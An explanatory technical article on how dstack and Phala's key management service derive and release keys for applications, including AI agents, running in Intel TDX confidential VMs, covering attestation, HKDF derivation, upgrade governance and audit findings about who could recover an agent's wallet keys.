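# How dstack and Phala key management services derive an AI agent's keys, and who could recover them

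## Why an agent in an enclave gets its keys from a separate service

dstack is an open-source framework for running ordinary software containers inside virtual machines that the processor shields from their host. It began as the blockchain project Phala's version of a design by Andrew Miller of Flashbots, an organisation that does research on Ethereum, as an early Dstack README acknowledges. Some of the programs that run on it are AI agents, which call a language model in a loop and act on what it returns: they post messages, hold accounts and pay for things. An agent of this kind needs secrets that outlast any single run. One private key controls its cryptocurrency wallet, another key encrypts its disk, and passwords open its accounts. Anyone with a copy of these secrets can act as the agent, and an observer may have no means of telling the difference.

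In the setup Phala recommends for production, a key management service (KMS) computes the agent's lasting keys from a root key and the application's identity, then releases them to machines that pass its checks. The agent's independence therefore depends partly on the people who control the KMS. The reason for accepting this dependence is how the protective hardware handles secrets.

### What the hardware can prove

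A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the hardware's owner. Intel makes two kinds. Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which is older, protects a single process, known as an enclave. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, so developers can run existing containers without rewriting them. A virtual machine inside a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), though people often loosely call it an enclave too.

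Isolation alone would not help much, because the machine's owner could run a malicious program in isolation. The processor therefore also keeps measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the software it loads. A hash is a short value that changes if any part of the input changes. TDX has one register, MRTD, for the measurement of the earliest firmware. It has four more, RTMR0 to RTMR3, that software can extend but not reset. Extending a register replaces its value with a hash of the old value and the new data, so the final value depends on everything recorded and the order in which it was recorded.

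*Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes how each component measures the next as a dstack machine starts. The TDX module measures the firmware into MRTD. The firmware records the virtual hardware in RTMR0 and the Linux kernel in RTMR1, and RTMR2 covers the root file system. RTMR3 holds measurements specific to the application. According to the security firm zkSecurity (2025), which audited parts of dstack in May and June of that year, these include the application's identifier and its compose hash, which is the SHA-256 hash of the manifest that lists the application's containers and settings. dstack records both before the machine asks for any keys.

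To show a remote verifier what software it is running, the machine produces an attestation quote, a hardware-signed statement containing the current register values and 64 bytes chosen by the program. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to Intel, replays the log of recorded events to check that it produces the same register values, and compares those values with the ones expected for the published software. The program can put its public encryption key, or a hash of it, in those 64 bytes, so the verifier knows that a connection secured with that key ends inside the measured machine. Without this binding, zkSecurity explains, an attacker could attach somebody else's valid quote to their own key.

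A quote identifies software by its hash, so it reassures only people who can match the hash to source code that someone has read. Zhou and colleagues rely on open code and reproducible builds for this. A quote also covers only the software loaded when the processor signs, so it can't show which program the owner might load next week or whether that program will receive the same keys.

### Keys that die with the processor

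A CVM's memory is lost when the machine stops, so the agent must save anything it needs to keep to a disk. The disk is outside the protected area, so the agent has to encrypt the data, and it cannot store the encryption key unencrypted on the same disk. NEAR One (2026), a developer of the NEAR blockchain, explains that an application that reboots or moves to another machine must therefore recover the same key without ever having stored it.

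SGX solves half of this with sealing. The processor derives an encryption key from a secret unique to that chip, and the enclave uses the key to encrypt data before writing it out. After a restart, the same chip can derive the key again, but no other chip can. Secret Network, a blockchain project that stores its nodes' signing keys this way, notes that only the same system can unseal the data.

If the processor fails, or a hosting company withdraws the server, a backup of the encrypted disk cannot be decrypted on any replacement, even one that runs identical code. If a wallet's key existed only on that disk, its money can never be moved. Another problem, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that nobody can change the chip's root secret. Once an attacker has extracted it, that chip stays vulnerable even after Intel fixes the flaw the attacker used.

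TDX does not offer sealing at all. *Loose SEAL*, a post on the Flashbots research forum about joint work with Miller, describes a way to restore it by running a small SGX enclave beside the virtual machine on the same processor. It works as follows:

1. The virtual machine generates a temporary key pair and sends the enclave a quote that contains the public key.
2. The enclave verifies the quote and compares platform identifiers, to make sure that the request comes from the same physical machine.
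3. It derives a key from its own SGX sealing key and the measurements in the quote, then encrypts the result to the temporary public key.
4. It returns the encrypted key with a quote of its own, which contains a hash of that ciphertext, so that the virtual machine can detect a forgery.

The enclave stores nothing and returns the same output each time. This approach suits only servers whose operator controls the physical machine, because a cloud customer cannot ensure that both halves end up on the same processor. A reader on the forum objected that being tied to one chip was hardly a limitation, since that is the purpose of sealing, and that anything more portable would amount to a general key management service. The post's author agreed and pointed to work on such a service in dstack.

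dstack keeps the sealed design as its local key provider mode. zkSecurity found that when an application's manifest does not enable the KMS, the CVM gets its keys from a local SGX provisioner. Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* describes a variant for dstack-cloud, the edition for Google's and Amazon's clouds, that relies on a security chip (a TPM) at Google and the corresponding Nitro component at Amazon. Phala intends the mode for development, testing and single machines, because two CVMs cannot share a key under it, but it is the default in dstack-cloud, according to Phala's *Configuration Reference*. On Phala Cloud, the company's hosted service, the KMS is on by default and the local provider is off, according to Phala's API page *Provision compose file update*.

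An owner who wants no human ever to reach the agent's keys might prefer the local mode, because there is no root key held elsewhere for anyone to misuse. Under the *Loose SEAL* derivation, the key also depends on the code's measurements, so a new version of the code, with a new compose hash in RTMR3, would get a different key and could not open the old disk. This blocks bug fixes as well as malicious changes.

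### A governed service in place of the chip's secret

Phala responded by moving the secret out of the chip. The "root of trust" is the hardware component that holds the root secrets, verifies what runs above it and issues attestations. Zhou and Yin observe in *Early Thoughts on Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, a draft on the same forum, that this component measures software and derives keys for it, and that a program could do both. The program would be a KMS with its own secrets. It would request each machine's native hardware quote, check it, and send the derived keys over an encrypted channel that ends inside the checked machine.

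The most obvious benefit of a separate key service is that an application can move between machines. It gets the same keys on any approved machine, so its wallet and encrypted files survive the loss of a server. The service also makes upgrades possible, because the people who govern it can let a new version of the code open data that the old version saved. The service can also change keys periodically, which limits how much a thief can read with any one key.

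In *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, a follow-up on the details of the protocol, Zhou and Yin make it a fundamental assumption that attackers can compromise a TEE. Someone who extracts a chip's root secrets can imitate the chip in ordinary software and sign any quote, and no processor update can undo that. A separate service can refuse every chip in that product line and move the applications elsewhere. Each machine holds only its own application's keys, so compromising one machine exposes only that application.

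A service that knows the root key can derive every key in the system. Zhou and Yin list the risk of centralisation as the drawback of their idea, because someone has to keep the secrets confidential, protect the integrity of the code and keep the service running. To decentralize the service, they proposed dividing the root secrets among independent nodes by multi-party computation, which lets several computers use a secret that none of them holds in full. Attackers would have to control a majority of the nodes, typically two-thirds, and the service would survive the failure of up to a third. Each node would run in a TEE to make collusion harder, and smart contracts (programs on a blockchain) would set the rules for nodes and hardware.

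Phala's predecessor system, already in operation, was more modest than the proposal. It was a network of SGX machines governed by the votes of a blockchain community, and on 24 September 2024 it had 11 key-holding nodes, called Gatekeepers, and around 39,570 worker machines. It already separated applications from the chips they ran on. But TEEs alone protected its root secrets, without multi-party computation, and operators triggered key rotation by hand after a catastrophe. The network is therefore good evidence that a service can replace hardware sealing at scale, but no evidence for the threshold protection that the proposal offers as its solution to centralisation.

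Readers on the forum questioned the word "root". One pointed out that the service does not replace Intel's root of trust, since it still relies on Intel's keys to verify a machine, and described the proposal as a layer of governance around Intel's attestation. Yin and Zhou's side accepted that description of the attestation and considered a better name, but said the larger gain was an identity that an application can take from one machine to another. Another reader asked what protection remains once a key reaches the application's own TEE, where security again depends on that piece of hardware. The reply was that a compromised machine reveals its own key and not the others'. That is a fair answer for a network with thousands of applications, but much less reassuring for an agent whose only wallet key was on the compromised machine.

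A participant from Oasis, another blockchain with TEE-based key managers, objected to the structure itself, arguing that the central authority need not derive keys at all. Because applications need different trade-offs, he suggested, a blockchain could protect the integrity of published policies while separate key manager committees each followed their own policy. The choice matters to an agent's owner because a single failure exposes more when more applications share one root. In dstack, one KMS root serves many applications, and each application may have its own rules.

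### The parts of dstack that handle keys

The guest agent, which is not an AI agent, runs inside each CVM. It gets quotes from the hardware and passes keys to the application's containers, which reach it through a local socket. The KMS runs in its own TEE. According to dstack's project page, it verifies quotes before releasing keys and derives the same keys each time for the same attested application.

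The host manager, dstack-vmm, runs on the physical server, outside the protected area. It creates, starts and stops the CVMs, and whoever operates the server controls it. zkSecurity treats it as untrusted. It passes configuration into each CVM through a shared folder, including the address of the KMS, so a dishonest host could direct a CVM to a false KMS. Phala therefore has the CVM and the KMS check each other's attestation when they connect, at least in the version for TDX machines on Google's cloud.

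Operator access also depends on the operating system image. dstack's production image leaves out the command shells and remote-login servers that an administrator might use to get in. Its development image includes them, so the operator of an agent running on it could log in. Anyone could detect the development image by comparing the agent's measurements with the published values.

### What it means to say that an agent alone holds its keys

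According to Phala's chronology, an AI agent named tee_hee_he began posting on Twitter (X) on 29 October 2024. Members of the AI company Nous Research and of Teleport, a Flashbots project, built it as an experiment and ran it on dstack. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, the makers' own account, claims that the agent had exclusive ownership of its Twitter account and exclusive control of an Ethereum key.

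The Ethereum key was simple to secure because the program generated it inside the TEE and never passed it to any outside call. The Twitter account was harder, since humans had opened it and knew its password. The makers typed the credentials of an email account into the program, which checked that the account had no recovery options and replaced its password with one it had generated. The program then logged in to Twitter, set a new password, changed the linked email address to the account it now controlled, and removed the phone number, the connected apps and all open sessions. Immediately after the reset, it produced a quote containing the name of the Twitter account. Anyone who audited the code and matched its hash could conclude that the humans had locked themselves out.

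The lockout was temporary. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account credentials to a debug log so that the administrator could recover the account or hand it to another AI. Nous Research disclosed this, and also that they could shut down the only machine running the agent. The language model ran elsewhere, through OpenRouter, which the makers had to trust to run it faithfully. The claim was therefore that for the first week nobody outside the TEE could hold the credentials, and it depended on the same code that would then disclose them.

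The claim that "nobody else holds the key" has to cover more when a KMS supplies the key than when a program makes and keeps it inside one machine. Someone may *read* the key, so that a copy leaves the protected memory. This happened by design in tee_hee_he's timed release, and it could also happen through an attack on the processor. Whoever has the copy can then sign anything from any computer, while the agent's own attestation quotes remain valid.

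A person may instead *re-derive* the key. The KMS computes keys by a fixed procedure, so anyone who has the root key and the application's identifier can repeat the computation elsewhere. They need no access to the agent's machine and leave no trace on it. Even a thorough audit of the agent's code would not rule this out, because the risk comes from whoever holds the root key.

A person may also use the key through new code without ever seeing it. Zhou and Yin call this the "stealthy deployer attack". A developer deploys an honest, open-source application that people come to trust. Without telling anyone, the developer then has the KMS accept an upgrade that dumps users' private data, and later upgrades again to remove the evidence. If the application is an agent with a wallet, the interim version could also sign a payment to the developer. The signature would be valid, and the hardware would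 have worked as designed.

Zhou and Yin argue that requiring several people to approve each upgrade would not solve this, because outsiders still could not see the upgrade happen. They conclude that every change in who may receive keys must begin on a blockchain, in public view. Even if the change is public, though, the interim version could also export the key itself, and restoring the original code would not erase that copy.

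## How keys are derived from an application's identity

dstack's key management service (KMS) keeps two root keys and recomputes an application's keys each time an approved machine requests them, rather than keeping a database with one random key for each application. dstack's *Nitro-KMS Walkthrough*, a guide to running the KMS on Google's cloud, describes application keys as "derived, not stored". An agent's wallet key therefore has no database entry to delete, and it remains recoverable even years after the agent stopped running.

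### One secret, many keys

A key derivation function makes many keys out of one secret. dstack uses a standard one called HKDF. According to the source code of BearSSL, a cryptography library, the document that defines HKDF is RFC 5869, and its building block is HMAC. HMAC is a hash that takes a secret key as well as a message, and nobody without the key can predict its output. HKDF has two phases:

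1. In the extract phase, HMAC condenses the input secret into an intermediate key of fixed length. The caller may add a salt, which is an extra value that need not be secret.
2. In the expand phase, HMAC uses the intermediate key to hash a label. RustCrypto's *Crate hkdf*, the documentation of an implementation in the Rust language, calls this label the "info" string. One intermediate key can serve for any number of labels.

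With SHA-256 as the hash and a 32-byte key as the result, the whole calculation is:

    intermediate key = HMAC(salt, secret)
    derived key      = HMAC(intermediate key, label ‖ 1)

The sign ‖ joins two strings, and the 1 is a counter that matters only when the caller wants more than 32 bytes.

Neither line contains anything random, so the same secret and label give the same key on any computer. Changing one character of the label gives an unrelated key. An attacker with one derived key would have to recover the intermediate key to compute another, and the best known way to do that is to guess among 2^256 possibilities. An attacker who steals every key on one agent's machine therefore learns neither the root key nor other agents' keys.

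All of this protection comes from the secret, because the labels are public or easy to find. In dstack, the most important label, the app_id, appears in the event log that accompanies an attestation quote.

### Where the app_id comes from

zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) explains the default rule. The system computes the SHA-256 hash of the application's first manifest and keeps the first 20 of its 32 bytes as the app_id. The manifest covers the description of the containers, the names of the environment variables that the application accepts, an optional script that runs before the containers start, and settings such as whether the logs are public. A later change to any of these gives the application a new compose hash, but the app_id stays as it was.

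The app_id is a field in the file `.instance-info`, which the host passes to the CVM through the shared folder. The setup program inside the CVM fills in the field only if it is empty. Otherwise it accepts the existing value and records it in RTMR3 beside the hash of the manifest it received. The app_id equals the beginning of the compose hash on the first start, but no longer does after an update.

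A dishonest host could write another agent's app_id into this file, and HKDF would derive that agent's keys from it. The derivation doesn't prevent this, so the KMS must check that the app_id and the compose hash belong together before it releases anything.

Under the default rule, two people who deploy the same manifest get the same app_id. If one KMS approves both machines, both agents receive the same signing key and control the same wallet. The manifest fixes the names of the environment variables but not their values, so the second deployer can choose different values and perhaps make the agent behave differently. In their forum draft, Zhou and Yin avoided the collision by adding to the label the deployer's identity and a nonce, a number that distinguishes otherwise identical deployments.

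On-chain governance also avoids this. The app ID then "comes from deploying a contract", according to Phala's *getAppEnvEncryptPubKey*, and has 40 hexadecimal characters, or 20 bytes, the length of an Ethereum address. dstack's *CLAUDE.md*, the repository's guide for AI coding tools, lists the deployment steps: register the application on the blockchain, add the compose hash to the permitted list, then start the machine with the app ID. The address is unique to that contract and contains no information about the containers, so the app ID is unconnected to the application's code even at first deployment.

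A second identifier, the instance_id, distinguishes the machines that run one application. According to zkSecurity, it is the SHA-256 hash of a random seed joined to the app_id, again cut to 20 bytes. The host stores the value, so a machine keeps the same instance_id when it restarts or receives new code. The manifest setting `no_instance_id` leaves the instance_id empty.

### The keys that a machine receives

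The KMS stores two root keys in separate files. The root certificate key signs certificates, and the root signing key is on secp256k1, the curve Ethereum uses for its wallets. The disk key and the wallet key are derived from different root keys, though Phala's glossary simplifies the hierarchy to a single RootKey at the top.

The table combines the formulas in the walkthrough with the account of the application's certificate authority by Zhou and colleagues.

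| Key | Secret that enters HKDF | Label | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application certificate authority key | Root certificate key | app_id | Certifies the application's encrypted connections |
| Disk key | Root certificate key | app_id, instance_id and the text "app-disk-crypt-key" | Unlocks the machine's data disk |
| Environment key | Root certificate key | app_id and the text "env-encrypt-key" | Decrypts passwords and settings supplied at deployment |
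| Application signing key | Root signing key | app_id | Serves as the parent of wallet keys |

The fixed pieces of text make the disk and environment keys different, although both come from the same root and application. None of the labels includes the compose hash.

Only the disk key depends on the machine. When a CVM first starts, its setup program formats the data disk with LUKS, Linux's standard disk encryption, and locks it with the disk key. To open that disk on a replacement server, the new CVM must present the old instance_id as well as the app_id, so the operator must move the `.instance-info` file with the disk. If the manifest sets `no_instance_id`, the instance_id field in the formula is empty and every machine of the application shares one disk key.

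The environment key lets a developer give an agent secrets, such as an email password, without showing them to the host. The developer's tool sends the app_id to the KMS, receives the public half of the key, and encrypts the secrets with it. The host stores the encrypted secrets, and the CVM decrypts them with the private half. (Phala's API page describes the public key as an RSA key, but zkSecurity and dstack's repository guide describe a different method, X25519.) The KMS signs the public key it sends, and Phala tells developers to check that the signer is on a list they trust before encrypting the secrets. Without that check, someone impersonating the KMS could supply their own public key and read the secrets.

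This channel keeps secrets from the host, but the person who typed them still knows them. If an agent's wallet key arrived as an environment variable, that person can also use the wallet, however good the hardware is. The channel also does not prove who wrote the values, because anyone who obtains the public key can encrypt to it. zkSecurity found that a host could replace the stored file with its own values, as long as it used variable names that the manifest allows. For an agent, a replaced value might be the access key for its language model. Phala expanded its security guide in response and planned a launch token to authenticate the file's contents.

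### From getKey to a wallet

The setup program saves the delivered keys in a file inside the CVM. When the agent needs a wallet, its code calls `getKey` through the guest agent's local socket and supplies a path, which can be any string, such as `wallet/ethereum`. The guest agent applies HKDF again, this time with the application signing key as the secret and the path as the label, and returns 32 bytes. The KMS takes no part in this step and needs no information about the wallet.

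For an Ethereum wallet, the full descent is as follows:

    application signing key = HKDF(root signing key, app_id)
    derived key             = HKDF(application signing key, path)
    wallet's private key    = SHA-256(derived key)

The last line comes from `toViemAccountSecure`, a helper in Phala's JavaScript SDK. An older helper skips the final hash, and Phala keeps it only for applications that have not migrated. The two helpers therefore produce unrelated Ethereum addresses from the same derived key. To reconstruct an agent's wallet from the root key, someone would need the app_id, the path and the choice of helper, and the last two are public if the agent's code is public.

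This derivation does not use the instance_id, so every machine that runs the application can derive the same wallet. An attacker who breaks into any one of them gains access to that shared wallet.

`getKey` also accepts a purpose. According to Phala's page about the function, only the path enters the derivation, and the purpose affects only the signatures that come with the key. Phala's README for the software kit lists the app_id, path, purpose and algorithm as the inputs that together always return the same key. Both can be true, because the same four inputs would return the same key even if the purpose had no effect on it. But if the page about the function is right, a developer who uses one path with two purposes will get the same wallet both times. Different paths give different keys under either description.

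Phala recommends putting a version number in the path, such as `/v1` or `/v2`. This helps a developer replace a key, but it does not prevent new code from using an old one, because the caller chooses the path and version 2 of the code can still request the `/v1` key. Putting the compose hash in the path has the same flaw. Code can get its own compose hash from the guest agent and append it, but its successor can append the old hash instead. Paths do not separate the containers within a CVM either, because a request does not identify the container that made it. Any container with access to the socket can request the key at the wallet's path.

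Since version 0.5.7, the guest agent can also sign data itself and return only the signature. This reduces the risk that a faulty program logs a private key. It does not protect against new code written to misuse the key, since that code can also request signatures.

### The signatures that link a wallet to the root

A wallet address looks the same whether its key came from dstack or from somebody's laptop. To let outsiders tell the difference, `getKey` returns a chain of signatures with the key. The chain has two links:

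1. The KMS uses the root signing key to sign the application's signing key. The CVM receives this signature at startup, together with its keys.
2. The guest agent uses the application's signing key to sign the newly derived key. The signed message includes the purpose, so a signature made for one purpose does not fit another.

After checking both signatures, a verifier needs an authentic copy of the root's public key. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough on the Flashbots forum, starts from the KMS contract, which has a public address and records the measurements of the KMS programs. Zhou and colleagues include the root's public key among the entries that let outsiders verify the KMS.

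The signatures alone show that someone with the root signing key signed the application's key, and that someone with the application's key signed the wallet's key. Phala describes the chain as proof that a key originated inside a genuine TEE, but this holds only if the root signing key and the application's key have both stayed inside approved machines. Anyone who obtains a leaked root signing key can derive the wallet's key on an ordinary computer and produce a valid chain for it.

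The chain also does not show which version of the code controls the wallet today. An update leaves the application's signing key unchanged, so a chain that the agent published under audited code remains valid after an update replaces that code. To identify the current code, a verifier must request a fresh attestation quote and read the compose hash in it. The quote covers only the machine that produced it, and another machine with the same app_id but different code may hold the same wallet key.

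### A key for the code or a key for the name

Descriptions of dstack's keys differ on whether they belong to an application's code or to its name. A key tied to the code changes whenever the program does, while a key tied to the name stays the same through every update. Which one is used determines whether someone who can change an agent's code also gains control of its money.

Zhou and Yin's forum draft, which predates the paper, ties keys to the code. Its formula for the key that encrypts stored data is:

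    SealingKey = KDF(RootKey, (deployer_id, app_hash, nonce, "seal", epoch))

The app_hash is the measurement of the application, and epoch is a number that the service advances to rotate the key. Updating the application changes app_hash and therefore the key, which the draft treats as a special case of key rotation. The draft also says that an upgraded application can decrypt the data its predecessor saved, which requires the service to hand over the old key or have the data encrypted again. It does not specify how that handover would work. Phala later republished the draft in its documentation as *Key Management Protocol*, so a reader could easily mistake the formula for a description of the running system.

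The 2025 dstack paper is ambiguous about whether an application's identifier changes when its code is upgraded. Zhou and colleagues define the identifier as a hash of the application's code and configuration, which sounds like the draft's app_hash. But they also describe an upgrade in which new code, once the app contract permits it, has full access to the application's encrypted data. These passages are consistent only if the identifier is a hash of the code as first deployed. That is the default rule in zkSecurity's audit, which predates the paper by three months. The paper's definition does not fit on-chain governance, where the identifier is a contract's address.

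dstack's project page describes the keys as bound to each application's "attested identity". The phrase is accurate, because the app_id is part of what the hardware attests. It can still mislead a reader who assumes that attestation concerns code. The compose hash is in the same quote, but the KMS uses it to decide whether to release the keys and not to calculate them.

In its audit, zkSecurity examined the test setup in dstack's README, whose KMS had no rule about which updates to allow. The KMS returned the original keys whatever the compose hash was. A malicious host could add a script to the manifest that would run with full privileges inside the CVM and could send out the long-term keys. The quote contained the changed compose hash, but nothing compared it with an approved value. Phala extended its documentation to cover this case. Under the draft's formula, the altered manifest would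 have received different keys, so the missing check would not have exposed the original ones.

There is therefore a strong case for tying keys to the code when an owner wants a promise that nobody can revise. If the audited program limits each payment to a small sum, no later program could get the key and spend more, even with the approval of everyone who governs the application. The promise has two gaps. Whoever holds the root key can still calculate every key, because they can enter any app_hash. And a hash of the manifest fixes the program only if the manifest does. zkSecurity pointed out that a manifest may refer to a container image by a changeable tag such as `latest`. Someone with access to the image registry could then replace the program without changing the compose hash. Naming each image by its own hash prevents this, and Phala agreed to describe this step as mandatory for production.

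Tying keys to the exact code would make software hard to repair, because each update would change the keys. A service can re-encrypt stored files under a new key, but a wallet's address comes from its key, so the agent would have a new address after each update. It would have to move its money there, and other people and contracts that used the old address would need the new one. If a fault prevented the old version from signing, nobody could move the money. An agent meant to run for years would probably meet such a fault at some point, which is a good reason to tie keys to the name, as the deployed system does. However, the owner's promises about the code are then only as reliable as the rules for approving updates.

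### Two versions on two machines

Suppose an agent has the app_id A and runs on two machines with different instance_ids. Version 1 of its code limits payments to 100 dollars a day per recipient. The developer then updates both machines to version 2, which has no limit, and the KMS approves the new version. In the table, matching labels mean the same key. The last column applies the forum draft's formula, with the deployer, nonce and epoch unchanged.

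| Code and machine | Disk key | Environment key | Wallet key at `wallet/ethereum` | Sealing key in the forum draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, machine 1 | D1 | E | W | S1 |
| Version 1, machine 2 | D2 | E | W | S1 |
| Version 2, machine 1 | D1 | E | W | S2 |
| Version 2, machine 2 | D2 | E | W | S2 |

Version 2 inherits wallet W and everything version 1 saved on the disks. It can spend the whole balance in one payment, and the blockchain will accept the signature, because the $100 limit existed only in version 1's code. If the developer updates machine 1 first, both versions control the same money until machine 2 is updated, so the limit on machine 2 doesn't protect that money.

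A developer could instead deploy version 2 as a new application. Its default app_id would be the beginning of its own compose hash, and all its keys would be new. Version 1 would have to send its money to the new wallet in transactions that its own rules permit, at 100 dollars a day, and these would be visible on the blockchain. This would effectively tie the wallet to the code without changing dstack's formulas, but only if the KMS never accepts a different compose hash for the old app_id.

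### A random key made inside the machine

An owner who distrusts the derivation might tell the agent to generate a random wallet key inside the CVM, as tee_hee_he's code did for Ethereum, instead of calling `getKey`. Someone holding the root signing key could not then derive the wallet key from it, whatever label they used.

The randomness has to come from a source the host cannot influence. By default, Linux gathers much of its randomness from the timing of hardware events, which the host controls in a CVM. zkSecurity therefore stressed that the system must mix in enough output from the processor's random number generator. It found that dstack configured Linux to trust the processor's generator and discard randomness from the boot loader, but it wanted assurance that enough of the processor's output reached Linux's randomness pool. A predictable wallet key would be worse than a derived one,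 since an attacker could guess it without the root key.

The natural place to keep the key is the CVM's encrypted disk, but the disk key comes from the root certificate key, the app_id and the instance_id. Someone who has the root certificate key can calculate the disk key. The host has the encrypted disk and the file with both identifiers. Together, these two parties can open a copy of the disk on another computer and read the random wallet key from it. (LUKS encrypts the data with a separate key of its own and locks that one with the disk key, so the copy must include the disk's header. A full copy does.)

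A random key is somewhat harder to steal than a derived one. A thief who has the root signing key needs only public information to get a derived wallet's key, but to get a random key they also need the disk, from the server or a backup. The extra step doesn't stop people who run both the KMS and the servers, because they already have the root key and the disk. The agent can permanently destroy a random key by erasing every copy, which it cannot do with a key that the KMS can recompute. But an accident that destroys the disk and its backups also destroys a wallet that uses a random key.

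The random key adds no protection against new code. After an approved update, machine 1 receives the same disk key as before, and the setup program opens the disk before it starts the containers. Version 2 can then read the wallet key from a file, without anyone stealing a root key or copying a disk.

Encrypting the file a second time with a key from `getKey` does not protect it from the new version, which can make the same call. It also does not stop someone who takes the root keys from the KMS, since dstack's walkthrough places both root keys on the same encrypted disk. A password that a person types in would keep out the new code until somebody entered it again, but that person could also open the file if they had a copy of the disk.

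The agent could instead hold the random key only in memory. Restarting the machine with new code would erase the key, so neither the developer nor the holders of the root keys could recover it through dstack's key system. A power failure would also erase it. To survive one failure, the agent could run on several machines and give the key to another machine only after checking a quote that shows the same compose hash. dstack's KMS nodes use a similar method to share their root key. The agent's audited code, rather than the KMS, would then control who receives the wallet's key. But the money would be lost if all the machines stopped at once, and a repaired version could receive the key only if the original code allowed it.

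## How the service decides whether a machine may have the keys

dstack's derivation gives an agent's keys to any machine that presents the right app_id, so the agent's wallet is only as safe as the decision to release them. The KMS makes this decision each time a machine boots. It takes the measurements that the machine recorded while starting and compares them with rules that usually sit outside the KMS program.

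### From power-on to the key request

To start a CVM, the host launches QEMU, an open-source machine emulator, with firmware, a Linux kernel, a small temporary file system called the initrd, and an image of the main root file system. The host could substitute any of these, which is why each stage leaves a measurement of the next. The definition of the registers by dstack and the account of the setup program by zkSecurity together give this sequence:

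1. The TDX module hashes the firmware into MRTD.
2. The firmware records the virtual hardware in RTMR0, including the number of processors and the amount of memory, and the kernel in RTMR1.
3. The kernel records its command line and the initrd in RTMR2. The command line contains the hash of the root file system.
4. The initrd mounts the root file system through dm-verity, a Linux feature that rejects any data that does not match that hash.
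5. dstack's setup program copies the host's configuration files into the CVM and hashes the manifest. It records the app_id, the compose hash and the instance_id in RTMR3, followed by a marker named `boot-mr-done`.
6. The setup program asks the KMS for the keys.
7. With the keys, it opens the data disk and decrypts the environment variables. Only then do the manifest's script and containers start.

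Before anything from the manifest can run, step 5 puts the manifest's hash in a register that no software can reset, so code from a malicious manifest cannot hide that hash.

Published descriptions of the registers differ. zkSecurity places the initrd in RTMR1, and a Phala page for Google's cloud places the kernel in RTMR0. These differences could mislead someone investigating why a value doesn't match, but they don't weaken the check, because verifiers compare values that a tool calculates from the image.

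A correct measurement shows which software loaded, not that the software is safe. zkSecurity's audit gives an example that it rated high severity. dstack had built its firmware in a configuration that assumes the host's virtual machine manager can be trusted, while dstack's own threat model assumes it is hostile. A machine with that firmware would still have matched the published hash. Phala switched to the configuration that treats the host as untrusted.

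### How the KMS recovers the compose hash

RTMR3 holds a single 48-byte value, from which nobody can read the compose hash. The machine therefore sends its event log with the quote, and the KMS repeats the calculation. Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026) gives the formula. The register starts at zero, and each event changes it as follows:

    digest       = SHA-384(event type ‖ ":" ‖ event name ‖ ":" ‖ content)
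    new register = SHA-384(old register ‖ digest)

If replaying the log produces the RTMR3 value in the signed quote, the log is authentic and the KMS can read the compose hash from it. For example, a host might start an agent with a manifest that hashes to H2 when the rules permit only H1. The host can change H2 to H1 in the log, but the replay then produces a different value from the one the processor signed.

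This works only if the operating system wrote the log accurately. A modified system could record H1 but run the containers from the other manifest, and its log would still replay correctly. The KMS therefore can't rely on the compose hash until it has verified, from MRTD and RTMR0 through RTMR2, that the machine is running an approved operating system.

RTMR3 is awkward for outsiders verifying an agent later because its final value can differ between two boots of the same agent. By the end of the boot it contains ten events, including the measurement of whichever KMS node answered. Phala instead recommends checking MR-CONFIG-ID, another field of the quote, which QEMU sets before the machine starts and the guest cannot change. When the agent uses a KMS, this field holds a hash of the compose hash, the app_id, the type of key provider and the KMS's public key, and anyone can calculate the expected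 value in advance.

But QEMU runs on the host, so a dishonest host can set the field to whatever an outsider expects. It is reliable only because dstack's setup program compares it with the manifest and stops the boot if they disagree, and a doctored operating system could omit that step. Phala's sample verifier checks Intel's signature and this field but not the registers that identify the operating system. Someone who copied it unchanged would accept such a machine. (The sample also calculates SHA3-256 where the text specifies Keccak-256, and these give different results.)

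### Why the quote must contain the TLS key

An agent may publish its quotes so that people can verify it, and anyone can copy them. The KMS therefore has to check that the machine at the other end of the connection is the one the quote describes.

TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, normally uses a certificate to tie a public key to a domain name. dstack uses an extension called RA-TLS (remote attestation TLS), whose certificates also carry a quote and its event log. The machine generates a new key pair, puts a hash of the public key in the quote's 64 free bytes, and creates a certificate containing the public key and the quote. During the handshake, the machine proves that it holds the private key.

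Without that hash, an attacker could put an agent's genuine quote in a certificate for their own key, and the KMS would send them the agent's keys. Copying the agent's whole certificate would not work, because the attacker lacks the matching private key and cannot finish the handshake.

The CVM needs the same assurance about the KMS, because a fake KMS could supply a wallet key that the fake's operator already knows. According to Phala, the CVM records a hash of the KMS's root public key in RTMR3 as the `key-provider` event, so an agent's later quotes would show whether its keys came from the wrong service. Someone would have to know the correct hash and check the quotes against it to notice.

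### What the KMS checks

The table lists the checks on the quote first, then the rules in dstack's README for its file-based backend. The last column shows which program decides.

| Check | What must hold | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware signature | The quote's signature leads back to Intel's root certificate | KMS |
| Log and connection | The log replays to RTMR3, and the quote contains the TLS key | KMS |
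| Firmware status | Intel's status for the platform is "UpToDate" | Backend |
| Operating system | The image hash is on the list of permitted images | Backend |
| Application | The app_id is known, and its list contains the compose hash | Backend |
| Device | The application's list contains the device ID, unless it permits any device | Backend |

dstack verifies signatures with a library that Phala rewrote in Rust. zkSecurity found that the library did not check Intel's list of revoked certificates. In June 2025 that list already included platform certificates revoked because their keys had been compromised. Phala added the check. zkSecurity also recommended a separate audit of the KMS and its message flows, which its own audit had not covered.

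The firmware status shows whether the processor's microcode and related components meet the current security level published by Intel. Requiring "UpToDate" keeps the keys away from machines with known vulnerabilities, but an agent may be unable to restart on a server whose operator is late installing a patch.

The host supplies the file that names the operating system image, so looking up a hash is not enough to check the operating system. A verifier has to calculate what MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 should contain for that image, given the processor count and memory size, and compare the results with the quote. The verification tool in Phala's *Verify the Platform* does this. dstack's settings for a self-hosted KMS include an address for downloading the image, which suggests that the KMS does the same.

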